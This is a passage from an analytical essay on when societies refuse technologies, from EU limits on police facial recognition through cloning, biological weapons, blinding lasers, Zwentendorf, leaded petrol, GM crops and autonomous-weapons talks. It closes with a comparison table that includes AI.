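### What police may still do

Under the Commission's non-binding guidance on Article 5, police may ask for authorisation to use live facial recognition in cases involving a defined set of serious crimes, or to prevent a specific threat such as a terrorist attack. Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* explains that they may not use it to identify a shoplifter, or set up cameras at a busy festival in the hope of spotting criminals. Police can rely on these exceptions only if their member state has passed its own law allowing them, so a national parliament that wants no live facial recognition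 can choose not to pass one.

The ban covers only live identification. Police may still run a face from last week's CCTV footage through a database if they follow the Act's rules for high-risk systems. Oakland's police asked for much the same distinction, and the city council refused.

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a version of the Act with no exceptions for live use. National governments wanted exceptions, and that December the negotiators agreed to some that let police weigh the seriousness of a crime, so the ban was no longer a red line. The decision was open, because Parliament had formally adopted the stricter option before giving it up in bargaining.

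### Nondecision or bargaining?

The expert group's case easily meets the first requirement of the four-part test. Metzinger and Bergmann made an identifiable demand at the group's request, and the leaked draft included it.

The deletion that stopped the demand is also documented, since the section on red lines was in the leaked draft but gone by 18 December 2018. The evidence about who was responsible is weaker. It comes from Metzinger and Pachl, who both opposed the change, and the person Pachl named would not comment. Their accounts agree with each other and with the texts, so industry members probably pressed for the deletion, though others may have wanted it too.

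Companies that sell facial recognition gained from the absence of red lines, as did trade associations that wanted no new laws. But a red line in voluntary guidelines would have done them little direct harm. It would have mattered mainly as a precedent for legislators, who later wrote prohibitions without it. Governments had as much to gain as companies, because they run armies, police forces and citizen-scoring schemes, but nobody in these accounts accuses them of interfering with the guidelines.

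The claim of a nondecision is weakest on the fourth requirement, that nobody rejected the demand on its merits. The members discussed the list at length and disagreed about the uses themselves, in particular how much concern each one raised. The dispute over long-term risks was plainly about merits, since one side thought those risks unrealistic. By Metzinger's own account, he lost an argument and could say so in a published dissent.

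What happened inside the group is therefore better described as ordinary bargaining, although the consensus rule made it easier to remove a prohibition than to keep one. Bachrach and Baratz would have called that a mobilization of bias. The case for a nondecision is stronger when applied to the public consultation. The group had already removed the section proposing an outright ban, so people who wanted one received a draft that neither proposed it nor explained the objections to it.

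Autonomous weapons come closest to meeting the whole test. In 2018 the European Parliament voted 566 to 47 for a resolution seeking talks on an international ban. The White Paper left the subject out, which made Metzinger and Coeckelbergh suspect the arms industry, though they offered no evidence. Legislators then excluded purely military systems from the AI Act, mainly because the EU's treaties leave national security to member states and because they considered international law a better place for such rules. These reasons concern who should decide and leave open whether anyone should build the weapons. They are also fair, since Parliament itself had asked for a treaty and governments were already discussing one at the United Nations.

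## How did refusal stay possible for human cloning and some weapons?

Expert advisers sometimes keep prohibitions in the advice they publish. In February 1997, scientists at the Roslin Institute in Edinburgh announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult's cell. Within four months, a commission had advised the US president to outlaw using the technique to make a child, and he had sent Congress a bill. Governments have also renounced biological weapons and blinding lasers, and Austria has refused to switch on a finished nuclear power plant. A sceptic can reply that these technologies were easy to refuse because each was dangerous, unreliable or of little use.

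### Two kinds of cloning

To make Dolly, the Roslin team replaced the nucleus of a sheep's egg with that of a mammary gland cell from an adult sheep. If this step worked with human cells, it could be the start of two kinds of cloning. In reproductive cloning, a doctor would place the resulting embryo in a woman's uterus, and she would give birth to a near genetic copy of an existing person. In research cloning, also called therapeutic cloning, a researcher would destroy the embryo to obtain stem cells, in the hope of growing tissue that a patient's immune system would accept.

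Eight days after the announcement, President Bill Clinton barred federal funding for cloning human beings. In *Memorandum on the Prohibition on Federal Funding for Cloning of Human Beings*, Clinton (1997) explained that existing limits on embryo research did not explicitly cover embryos created for implantation and did not bind every federal agency. In *Remarks Announcing the Prohibition on Federal Funding for Cloning of Human Beings* (1997), he also asked private laboratories to observe a voluntary moratorium while the National Bioethics Advisory Commission studied the question for 90 days.

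The National Bioethics Advisory Commission began its *Recommendations of the Commission* by writing that society had to decide "whether and how" to use the new power. Its members agreed that trying to create a child by cloning was morally unacceptable "at this time" because the technique was not safe for the fetus or the child. They asked Congress for a moratorium that would forbid it to everyone, whatever their source of funding, and lapse after three to five years unless Congress renewed it. They left open whether the country should eventually allow cloning or ban it permanently, because they wanted more time to debate the effects on families and on children's sense of identity.

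In June, Clinton announced his bill in *Remarks Announcing Proposed Human Cloning Prohibition Legislation* (1997). He said the commission had found cloning a human being "morally unacceptable to our society", leaving out the words "at this time", but his bill kept a review after five years. Pat Mooney, who ran the campaign group RAFI (later renamed ETC Group), thought the commission had been far too soft. According to ETC Group, he complained that it had reduced a broad moral debate to a question of safety and had only tried to stop people from implanting cloned embryos. His complaint shows that a body can recommend refusal without answering most of the objections.

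### Why Congress passed nothing

Members of both parties wrote bills to restrict human cloning, and none became law. *Cloning Policy in the United States* (2015), published in The New Atlantis, a journal that opposes all human cloning, traces the failure to a split already visible in the first bills. Most of those who wanted to ban making cloned embryos for any purpose were Republicans, while most of those who wanted to ban only placing one in a uterus were Democrats. Senator Dianne Feinstein's 1998 bill took the second approach. It would have set a fine of $1 million, explicitly protected research and expired after ten years. Opponents called such bills "clone-and-kill" laws because researchers could only freeze or destroy the cloned embryos they made.

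In July 2001 the House of Representatives passed a ban on all human cloning by 265 votes to 162, and it passed the ban again in 2003. The Senate never voted on it. A bill against reproductive cloning alone failed in the House in 2007 by 204 votes to 213.

A legislature can fail to ban reproductive cloning even when all its members want to. Suppose 55 of 100 senators want to ban all cloning, 45 want to ban only reproductive cloning, and each group prefers no law to the other's. If a bill needs 60 votes in practice, as Senate bills often do, neither version passes, and cloning a child stays legal. In 2001, Representative Brian Kerns tried to avoid this deadlock with a bill that banned cloning done with the intent to implant the embryo. The bill neither required nor forbade researchers to destroy cloned embryos, but it also failed.

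The President's Council on Bioethics, which George W. Bush set up in 2001, had the same difficulty. All its members opposed reproductive cloning. In June 2002, nine of them voted to allow research cloning under regulation, which seemed to be a majority of one because one member did not vote. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Human Cloning* (2006), two of the nine then switched to a moratorium to allow more discussion, not because they thought research cloning wrong, and the council recommended a four-year moratorium by ten votes to seven. Some members believed that the moratorium had been added at the last minute without adequate discussion. The invented council chair in the facial recognition example could likewise have added an option to win over a few members without changing anyone's view of the original choices.

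The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) partly filled the gap. In a 1998 letter to the boards that review research on human subjects, it wrote that anyone who wanted to clone a human being needed its permission, which it would refuse because of unresolved safety questions. Some legal scholars doubted that the agency had this power, since it rested on treating a cloned embryo as a kind of drug. The biotechnology industry accepted the FDA's authority and preferred it to a new law. By 2015, seven states banned all human cloning and ten banned only reproductive cloning, while more than half had no law on the subject. The United States still has no general federal statute against human cloning.

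### A European treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, moved faster. In January 1998, 19 countries signed a protocol to its biomedicine convention, which Laurance reported as the first binding international ban on human cloning. The *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* (1998) prohibits any intervention to create a human being with the same nuclear genes as another, living or dead, and allows no exceptions.

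The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Additional Protocol* (1998) gives a different reason from the American commission's. It says cloning endangers human dignity because it makes a person into an instrument, and that even an imaginable case in which this did not happen would not justify cloning. The protocol is therefore a red line, since better technique would not reopen the question as it would under the American commission's plan. The drafters also avoided the dispute that stopped Congress by taking no position on cloning cells for medical research and leaving the use of embryonic cells to a separate agreement.

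The protocol has held, but it does not cover all of Europe. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* lists 24 countries that have ratified it, most recently Türkiye in 2017, and nine that have signed without ratifying, including France and Italy. Germany and Britain have done neither, though both have banned reproductive cloning in their own laws. Britain could not sign in 1998 because it had not joined the parent convention. Any party can leave the protocol with a little over three months' notice, so its ban depends on governments continuing to support it.

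### The United Nations votes

In 2001, France and Germany asked the UN for a worldwide treaty against human cloning. They limited their proposal to reproductive cloning because they did not expect a broader one to succeed, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003). The General Assembly approved the idea without a vote that December. UN News' *Measures on terrorism, human cloning passed by General Assembly* (2001) reports that the two countries considered the threat to human dignity reason enough for a binding treaty.

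Talks opened in 2002 in a committee on a convention "against the reproductive cloning of human beings". The Center for Genetics and Society's *Cloning* (2002) observed that the name showed delegates had already settled one premise. The convention's name favoured refusal, just as calling a hearing "Winning the AI Race" favours deployment. A delegate who wanted to argue for cloning children would first have had to question the committee's purpose.

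United Nations delegates argued about cloning for research. Costa Rica, with the United States and more than 40 other countries, wanted a treaty against all human cloning. Belgium, with Britain, China, Japan and others, wanted to ban reproductive cloning everywhere and let each country ban, suspend or regulate other human cloning. In November 2003 Iran, speaking for the Organization of the Islamic Conference, moved to put the subject off for two years. India supported the delay, and UN staff recorded its delegate as saying that all states agreed on banning reproductive cloning but not on how to do it. The motion passed by a single vote. A month later the General Assembly shortened the delay to one year, but in 2004 delegates gave up on a treaty and began work on a nonbinding declaration.

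| Date | Body | Proposal | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2003 | Legal committee | Put the subject off for two years | 80 | 79 | 15 |
| February 2005 | Legal committee | Replace the paragraph on "all forms of human cloning" | 52 | 55 | 42 |
| February 2005 | Legal committee | Recommend the declaration | 71 | 35 | 43 |
| March 2005 | General Assembly | Adopt the declaration | 84 | 34 | 37 |

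The UN General Assembly's *United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning* (2005) asks states to ban all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as" they conflict with human dignity and the protection of human life. Britain took this as a call for a total ban and voted against it. Russia supported the text but hoped that countries would still allow research cloning.

The votes are a poor guide to what states thought about cloning children. Britain, China and Sweden voted against the declaration but told the committee that they opposed reproductive cloning. Norway already banned both kinds of cloning but voted against the declaration because it saw no merit in a non-binding text. Singapore's delegate said that people who wanted to ban medical research had "hijacked" a concern that everyone shared. Supporters of the wider ban could fairly reply that they considered destroying a cloned embryo the greater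 wrong and had no obligation to settle for the narrower ban. The declaration has not been followed by a treaty.

### What did states give up?

The record supports much of the sceptic's case. The Roslin team produced one lamb from 277 attempts, and in other animals the method often led to abnormal development. Clinton said that as far as he knew nobody was using federal money for human cloning, and that people in the biotechnology industry seemed glad to join a moratorium. Harold Varmus, director of the National Institutes of Health, called the feared uses "extremely unlikely", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Bans U.S. Funds for Human Cloning Research*. Governments that easily gave up reproductive cloning fought hard to keep research cloning, which they hoped would lead to treatments.

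Some people wanted to clone children. Richard Seed, a scientist in Chicago, announced in January 1998 that he intended to do it, and two fertility specialists, Severino Antinori and Panos Zavos, offered to help infertile couples this way. In December 2002 a company called Clonaid claimed that a cloned baby had been born, but it never released genetic tests to prove it. No one has verified the birth of a human clone. Bans and failed experiments could each explain that, so we can't tell from this which mattered more.

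The sceptic's case is strongest for the American commission and the FDA, because both objected mainly on safety grounds. The European protocol would face a real test only if cloning became safe, and no government has yet had to keep a ban on a method that worked reliably. In 2018, Chinese scientists announced that they had cloned two macaque monkeys with a version of the technique used to create Dolly the sheep, but most of their embryos failed.

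### Biological weapons

The United States had an arsenal of biological weapons when Richard Nixon became president in 1969. The year before, a nerve gas test in Utah had apparently killed thousands of sheep and embarrassed the army. Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a review of chemical and biological warfare that spring, and the national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, ordered one in May. Officials in several departments compared policies ranging from a full offensive capability to research for defence only, so renunciation was one of the options. The military chiefs wanted to keep some offensive research.

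On 25 November, Nixon announced that the United States would give up all biological weapons and limit its research to defensive work such as vaccines. He said the weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. He renounced the weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same.

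During treaty talks in Geneva, Britain proposed in 1968 to deal with biological weapons separately from chemical ones, which more armies had used and wanted to keep. The Soviet Union insisted on treating them together until 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972, while a treaty banning chemical weapons took another two decades. Separating the two let states agree on the easier ban first, as France and Germany later hoped to do with reproductive cloning.

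The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 and now has more than 185 parties. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had only forbidden using such weapons in war. Under the convention, parties may not develop, produce or stockpile biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful or protective purpose. This allows vaccine research, but it means that whether a laboratory's work is legal can depend on its purpose. The convention gives no body the power to inspect laboratories. A government that suspects cheating can consult the other parties or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

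The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that looked after the treaty, but it violated it on a vast scale. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, an organisation that secretly developed weapons while publicly making medicines and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992. The US State Department has reported in recent years that it believes Russia and North Korea still have offensive programmes, which both governments deny.

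In the earlier race game, a penalty had to grow as the chance of catching a violation shrank. The convention had neither inspectors nor a fixed penalty. Its parties had put refusal on the agenda, debated it and adopted it, but not all of them complied.

National self-interest may also explain Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons. They act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the side that uses them. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and its officials feared that poorer countries could make biological weapons cheaply, so a treaty banning them worldwide would protect an American advantage.

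This explains a good deal about Nixon's choice, but the weapons were not useless. American trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that aircraft could spread agents over very large areas. Soviet leaders thought biological weapons worth an enormous secret effort, even though they had nuclear weapons. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who defected in 1992, said his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. This fits the second version of the race game, in which each side gives up restraint because it doubts the other's.

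### Blinding lasers

At an international Red Cross conference in 1986, Sweden and Switzerland raised the idea of banning the use of lasers against people's eyes. Armies were already using lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, then held meetings of military, legal and medical experts between 1989 and 1991. It described the subject as one of unnecessary suffering. A laser that destroys the retina blinds a soldier for life, and surgeons can do little to repair the damage.

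Officials in some governments were unconvinced, arguing that it made little sense to forbid blinding an enemy whom soldiers could already legally kill. Supporters of a ban replied that armies would use lasers in addition to guns, adding blindness to the other injuries of war. They also warned that cheap portable lasers would spread to armed groups and criminals.

The United States at first opposed a ban on blinding lasers, then changed its position in September 1995, weeks before states met in Vienna to review a convention on inhumane weapons. On 13 October the states adopted the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, which forbids the use or transfer of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, even if that is only one of their functions. The ICRC welcomed it as the first time since the 1868 ban on exploding bullets that states had banned a weapon of military interest before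 anyone used it in battle. Campaigners against autonomous weapons often cite the protocol as a precedent.

The protocol banning blinding laser weapons took effect in 1998, and more than 100 states have joined it, including China, Russia and the United States. No army is confirmed to have used such a weapon in war since then.

Armies gave up very little under the protocol. They may still develop and make blinding lasers, aim lasers at an enemy's optical equipment, and use lasers that dazzle people temporarily. Accidentally blinding someone with a range-finder is not a violation. Commanders also had reasons to doubt the value of the banned weapons. Smoke and fog weaken a laser beam, goggles can block known wavelengths, and the commanders' own troops would have faced the same weapons if other armies had bought them.

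But the weapons were close to use. A Chinese company was advertising the ZM-87, a portable laser whose listed functions included damaging an enemy's eyes. The American army was developing a rifle-mounted laser to disable optical sights. It could also have blinded a soldier looking through the sight, though that was not its stated purpose. The army cancelled it in the month the protocol passed, which suggests that the ban, or the publicity around it, affected at least one purchase. States gave up a weapon that some engineers could build and some buyers wanted, although few generals thought they would need it to win.

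### Zwentendorf

Austria's nuclear power plant at Zwentendorf, north-west of Vienna, was ready to start in 1978. The country's electricity companies had begun building it in 1972 with government backing. From 1976, as opposition grew, the government held public information events on nuclear energy, which gave critics an audience and helped them organise. In June 1978, parliament passed a law to allow the plant to operate, but Chancellor Bruno Kreisky agreed to let voters decide whether the law should take effect.

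Austrians voted on 5 November 1978, and 50.5% said no. Fewer than 30,000 votes out of about 3.2 million separated the two sides, so the plant would have opened if 15,000 people had switched to yes. The wording of the question also mattered, because voters could reject the law and keep the reactor off, an option the invented council never had. In December, parliament unanimously prohibited nuclear power stations.

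People who had paid for the plant could see a vote against it as a waste of money. Economists hold that a sunk cost, meaning money that nobody can recover, should not affect the next decision. Even so, finishing a plant improves the case for using it. Suppose a plant costs 8 to build, produces electricity worth 10 and costs 3 to run and clean up. Before construction the project loses 1, so the country should not build it. Once the plant is built, switching it on gains 7. Voters who still refuse must think that uncounted dangers, such as an accident or waste that stays radioactive for millennia, outweigh that gain. Opponents of Zwentendorf therefore needed a stronger case in 1978 than they would have needed in 1971.

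Supporters of the Zwentendorf plant tried to reverse the result. Hundreds of thousands of people signed a petition in 1980 to repeal the prohibition, and another attempt failed in parliament in 1985. A year later, the Chernobyl disaster ended any realistic chance of opening the plant. In 1999 parliament wrote the ban on nuclear power into constitutional law, and the ban remains in force.

Austria could refuse more easily than most countries. Hydropower supplied most of its electricity, and Zwentendorf was to be its first nuclear plant, so no existing nuclear industry depended on the result. The vote was also partly about Chancellor Kreisky, who had hinted that he might resign if he lost. Some conservatives who supported nuclear power may have voted no to get rid of him. If enough of them did, the result did not show that most voters opposed nuclear energy. Kreisky stayed in office, and his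 party won the next year's election with a larger share of the vote.

Still, Austrians gave up more than anyone did in the other refusals. They had already paid for a working plant, and the electricity companies replaced it with a coal-fired station at nearby Dürnrohr, which polluted the air for decades.

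## How did refusal drop out of other technology debates, and what made the difference?

People proposed refusal in the debates over leaded petrol, genetically modified (GM) crops and autonomous weapons. In May 1925 the company that supplied lead additives for American petrol stopped selling them because people feared the fuel was poisonous. Unlike the reactor at Zwentendorf, leaded petrol came back. It was on sale again in 1926, and the United States did not finally ban it for cars until 1996. American agencies approved GM crops under rules that left no occasion to ask whether farmers should grow them at all. By November 2026, a campaign to ban autonomous weapons had produced an agreement to hold more talks.

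### Leaded petrol

Engines of the 1920s "knocked" when fuel burned unevenly in the cylinder, which wasted power and could damage the engine. In 1921 Thomas Midgley of General Motors found that a little tetraethyl lead prevented knocking. The chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service in October 1922 that the additive could seriously endanger the public and that making it had already poisoned several people. The additive went on sale in February 1923 under the name Ethyl.

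In October 1924 five men died after working with concentrated tetraethyl lead at a Standard Oil refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, and dozens more fell ill. Workers also died at plants in Deepwater, New Jersey, and Dayton, Ohio. Newspapers called the product "looney gas", and New York City, Philadelphia and the state of New Jersey banned it. The Ethyl Gasoline Corporation suspended sales on 5 May 1925.

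Two weeks later the Surgeon General, who headed the Public Health Service, held a conference that had refusal on its agenda. Its full title, on the cover of the US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a conference* (1925), gives its purpose as "to determine whether or not there is a public health question" in making, distributing or using leaded petrol.

The conference passed a resolution that asked for a committee of seven medical experts (US Public Health Service, *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health*, 1926). The resolution also endorsed the halt in sales, required public funding for the investigation, and called for a second conference with labour represented. All seven members worked for universities or state health departments, so industry had no seat, whereas companies and their lobbyists held half the seats on the European expert group that discussed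 red lines for AI. But the resolution limited the committee to the "retail distribution and general use" of the fuel and asked for an answer by 1 January if possible.

The narrow question excluded the deaths that had started the controversy. The Surgeon General's committee (1926) wrote that the poisonings in factories "threw no direct light upon the problem specifically laid before us". The deadline gave the investigators seven months, too little time to expose new people and wait for effects, so they went to south-western Ohio, where some drivers had used leaded petrol since 1923, and examined 252 men. Only the doctor who took each man's work history knew which group the man was in.

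| Group | Men | Share excreting more than 0.3 mg of lead per gram of ash |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers using ordinary petrol | 36 | 6% |
| Drivers using leaded petrol | 77 | 2% |
| Garage and pump workers, ordinary petrol | 21 | 6% |
| Garage and pump workers, leaded petrol | 57 | 15% |
| Factory workers exposed to lead dust | 61 | 83% |

The drivers showed no definite sign of absorbing lead from the fuel. The garage workers had absorbed a little more lead than workers in ordinary garages, but had no symptoms of poisoning. On 17 January 1926 the committee reported that there were "at present no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol, provided proper regulations controlled its distribution and use.

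The study was careful, but it was too small to reliably detect rare illnesses and too short to detect those that develop slowly. If the fuel had made one driver in a hundred ill within two years, a group of 77 would have had a 46% chance of containing no cases. All the subjects were adult men, so the study could not measure lead's effects on children, who absorb it more easily. The comparison group was also contaminated. Men who never touched leaded petrol excreted lead too, as did staff at the Public Health Service's laboratory, and the committee treated their levels as roughly normal. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that the typical American carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead.

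Committee members acknowledged several of these weaknesses, writing that the fuel might become more dangerous if its use spread, that longer experience might reveal chronic disease, and that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse". The same evidence could have supported the opposite conclusion, that there were not yet good grounds for putting the fuel back on sale. By asking for grounds to prohibit it, the committee left the burden of proof with people who wanted a ban.

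That sentence in the report changed the question from whether to allow leaded gasoline to what precautions to require. The second conference adopted the report unanimously two days later. Those present included Alice Hamilton, a leading expert on industrial poisons, and Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau, as well as men from Ethyl, du Pont and Standard Oil. *Regulations Proposed Following the Tetra-Ethyl Lead Investigation* then set out rules for states to adopt. According to the US Public Health Service, the rules for garages were chiefly meant to prevent carbon monoxide poisoning. In *Ethyl Gas*, a September article for the communist Daily Worker, Sparks (1926) mocked the signs announcing that Ethyl was back: "Of course, if you're a garage worker, maybe it isn't so good." The committee's own figures supported his point about garage workers.

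By the four-part test, this was a decision. The committee considered prohibition and gave reasons against it. But no occasion to reconsider remained. The committee said "at present" without setting a date for review, whereas the American cloning commission of 1997 wanted a ban that Congress would have to revisit within five years. The Public Health Service did not carry out the follow-up studies. Most research came instead from Robert Kehoe, who had presented work from Ethyl's laboratory to the 1925 conference and later ran a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati funded by Ethyl, General Motors and du Pont. He argued for decades that everyone naturally carries some lead and that it is harmless below a threshold.

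By 1959 the agenda had moved further. The US Public Health Service's *Public Health Aspects of Increasing Tetraethyl Lead Content in Motor Fuel* (1959) considered whether to add more lead. Its advisory committee did not object, but regretted that nobody at the Service had done the studies recommended in 1926.

Lead also had alternatives from the start, such as blending alcohol into petrol. *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead*, a paper by the historian Bill Kovarik, recounts that public health scientists insisted there were alternatives while General Motors insisted there were none. The 1926 committee compared leaded petrol with unleaded petrol, but not with other ways of preventing knock.

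The United States began phasing lead out of petrol in the 1970s, partly because lead ruins catalytic converters, which carmakers needed and fitted to most new cars from 1975. The Environmental Protection Agency also ordered cuts on health grounds, and the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell as sales of leaded petrol did. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

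### Genetically modified crops

A GM crop contains DNA that scientists have altered or inserted in a laboratory, such as a bacterial gene that lets maize produce a protein poisonous to certain insects. In 1984 the campaigner Jeremy Rifkin persuaded a federal judge to stop University of California researchers from spraying potato plants with bacteria altered to reduce frost damage. The agency that approved the test had not properly assessed its environmental effects, and the researchers did not run the test until 1987.

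By then the White House had settled how the government would handle the technology. Its Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, published in June 1986, held that existing laws were broadly adequate and divided the work among the FDA, the Department of Agriculture and the Environmental Protection Agency. Regulators were to judge a product's characteristics, not how it was made. In 1992 the FDA applied this principle to food and asked companies only to consult it voluntarily. By 1996 American farmers were growing GM soybeans and maize on a large scale.

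A breeder can make oilseed rape that survives a weedkiller by treating seeds with a chemical that causes random mutations and keeping the plants that survive spraying. Inserting a gene from a bacterium can make the plant resistant to the same weedkiller. An American regulator following the 1986 principle asks the same questions about both plants, such as whether they could become weeds. None of these questions covers the objection that scientists should not move genes between species, because that objection is to the process. In practice the principle had exceptions, since the Department of Agriculture's review often depended on whether a developer had used DNA from a plant pest.

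European lawmakers made the opposite choice. A 1990 directive required anyone who wanted to release or sell a GM organism to get consent first, and national governments voted on disputed applications. The mutated oilseed rape needed no such consent. In 1996, as unlabelled American GM soybeans began arriving in European ports, the British government admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably spread to people, which damaged trust in official assurances about food. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM products. The EU approved none between October 1998 and May 2004.

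No European body ever voted for this moratorium, which is why people call it "de facto". It meets the four-part test better than most cases of suppressed refusal, though here the suppressed demand was from companies that wanted to sell their crops. They filed applications, governments stopped the process before any decision on the merits, and politicians avoided angering voters. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, whose panel found in 2006 that the moratorium had caused undue delay but did not rule on whether GM foods were safe.

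After 2004 the EU resumed approving GM imports, and European farmers feed their animals millions of tonnes of GM soya a year. GM cultivation in Europe is limited, and almost all of it is one type of insect-resistant maize, grown mainly in Spain. A 2015 law allows governments to ban cultivation for reasons such as land use and farming policy as well as safety, and 17 countries and parts of two others soon did so.

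The American approach had a good scientific defence. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed hundreds of studies and found no substantiated evidence that foods from GM crops were riskier than conventional foods. They also found no sign that disease patterns differed between North America, where people had eaten these foods for two decades, and western Europe, where people mostly had not. If the only question is safety, judging the product is sensible and Europe's delay looks excessive. But critics also worried about companies controlling seeds, and the 1986 framework gave no agency the job of weighing that concern.

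Some refusal of GM crops continued in the United States. Voters in Mendocino County, California, banned growing them in 2004. That year Monsanto shelved a weedkiller-resistant wheat after North American farmers warned that foreign customers would stop buying. Europe's refusal therefore affected American decisions through the market, although neither federal agencies nor Congress had asked whether to grow the crop.

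### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human involvement. In April 2013 a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which sought a ban on developing, producing and using such weapons. The next year, states began discussing these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, to which governments had added the protocol on blinding lasers in 1995.

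The talks gradually moved towards how much control a human must keep, partly because some existing weapons already selected their own targets. The Phalanx gun, which the US Navy has used since 1980, fires automatically at incoming missiles once its crew switches it on. A ban on all such weapons could have covered it, and few governments wanted to give up a defence that protects sailors by reacting to missiles faster than people can.

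Many governments came to support a two-tier approach that would ban some autonomous weapons outright and allow the rest under conditions. In 2021 the ICRC proposed banning autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict and those designed to attack people. The conditions on other weapons would include human supervision and limits on the kinds of target, the area and how long a weapon operates. The campaign also came to seek a treaty combining prohibitions and regulations. This was a narrower refusal than the one it had sought in 2013, but it still included an outright ban on some weapons.

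In September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, a first step towards treaty talks, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch criticized the experts' final report for not reflecting all the progress they had made, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiation. The convention's review conference in November was the opportunity to start negotiating.

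Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that it should, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave the count halfway through the week. That was more than three-quarters of the convention's 128 parties. But the parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text.

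Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the wording as it changed.

| Time | Proposed task |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
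| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Negotiators removed prohibition from the text in the last ninety minutes. Lex International, a group that advocates a treaty, published Løvold's account, which relies partly on reports from a closed meeting, including one that Russia objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Farge (2026), a Reuters journalist, gives a similar outline in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, reporting that Russia's opposition had weakened the outcome, that the United States and Israel also opposed binding rules, and that negotiators had spent hours on a few words.

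The final agreement does not rule out a ban, and it leaves open whether future rules will be binding. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a Swiss foreign ministry release that describes the task as drafting an instrument "aimed at regulating the use" of the weapons. The description mentions neither a prohibition nor development, which the campaign had wanted to stop in 2013. The conference's Swiss chair called the deal a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks, but the ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

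This was bargaining, and everyone knew what the majority wanted. Opponents of a treaty have also argued on the merits for years, saying that existing laws of war already apply and that accurate weapons might spare civilians. But as in the European expert group, the consensus rule made a prohibition easier to remove than to keep. Løvold writes that the head of Russia's delegation reportedly insisted that Moscow had not authorised the team to accept negotiations of any kind, an objection that did not address the weapons themselves.

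### Seven cases side by side

The table compares these three cases with the four in which refusal stayed possible. GM crops have two rows because the answers differ between the two sides of the Atlantic. The last two rows place AI on the same scale.

| Case and outcome | Could a law name it precisely? | Already in use? | Who had to prove their case? | Who stood to gain from its use? | Could anyone check a ban? | Existing taboo? | Who decided? |
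|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning children: refused | Yes | No | People who wanted to do it | A few clinics and infertile couples | Partly, since genetic tests can identify a clone | Strong | National governments, a European treaty |
| Biological weapons: refused | Mostly, though vaccine research uses the same germs | In arsenals | Both sides, in an internal review | Military programmes | No | Strong | President Nixon, then a treaty |
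| Blinding lasers: refused | Yes, by their designed purpose | Close to sale | People who wanted a ban | A few arms makers and armies | Partly | Moderate | Treaty conference, by consensus |
| Zwentendorf: refused | Yes | Built, never started | Supporters, who needed a majority | Electricity companies and customers | Yes | No | Voters |
| Leaded petrol, 1926: allowed | Yes | Yes | People who wanted a ban | Car, oil and chemical companies, drivers | Yes | No | Expert committee, then the states |
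| GM crops, United States: allowed | Yes | No | People who wanted a ban | Seed companies and many farmers | Yes | No | White House and federal agencies |
| GM crops, Europe: rarely grown | Yes | Barely | Companies that wanted approval | Mainly foreign seed companies | Yes | Weak | National governments |
| Autonomous weapons: undecided | With difficulty | Some types | People who want a ban | Armies and arms makers | Poorly | Weak | Treaty conference, by consensus |
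| AI, live facial recognition by police | Yes | In some places | Usually people who want a ban | Police and vendors | Partly | Some | City councils and legislatures |
| AI, general-purpose models | With difficulty | Widely | People who want a ban | Developers, investors and users | For copied models, hardly | No | Mostly the companies |

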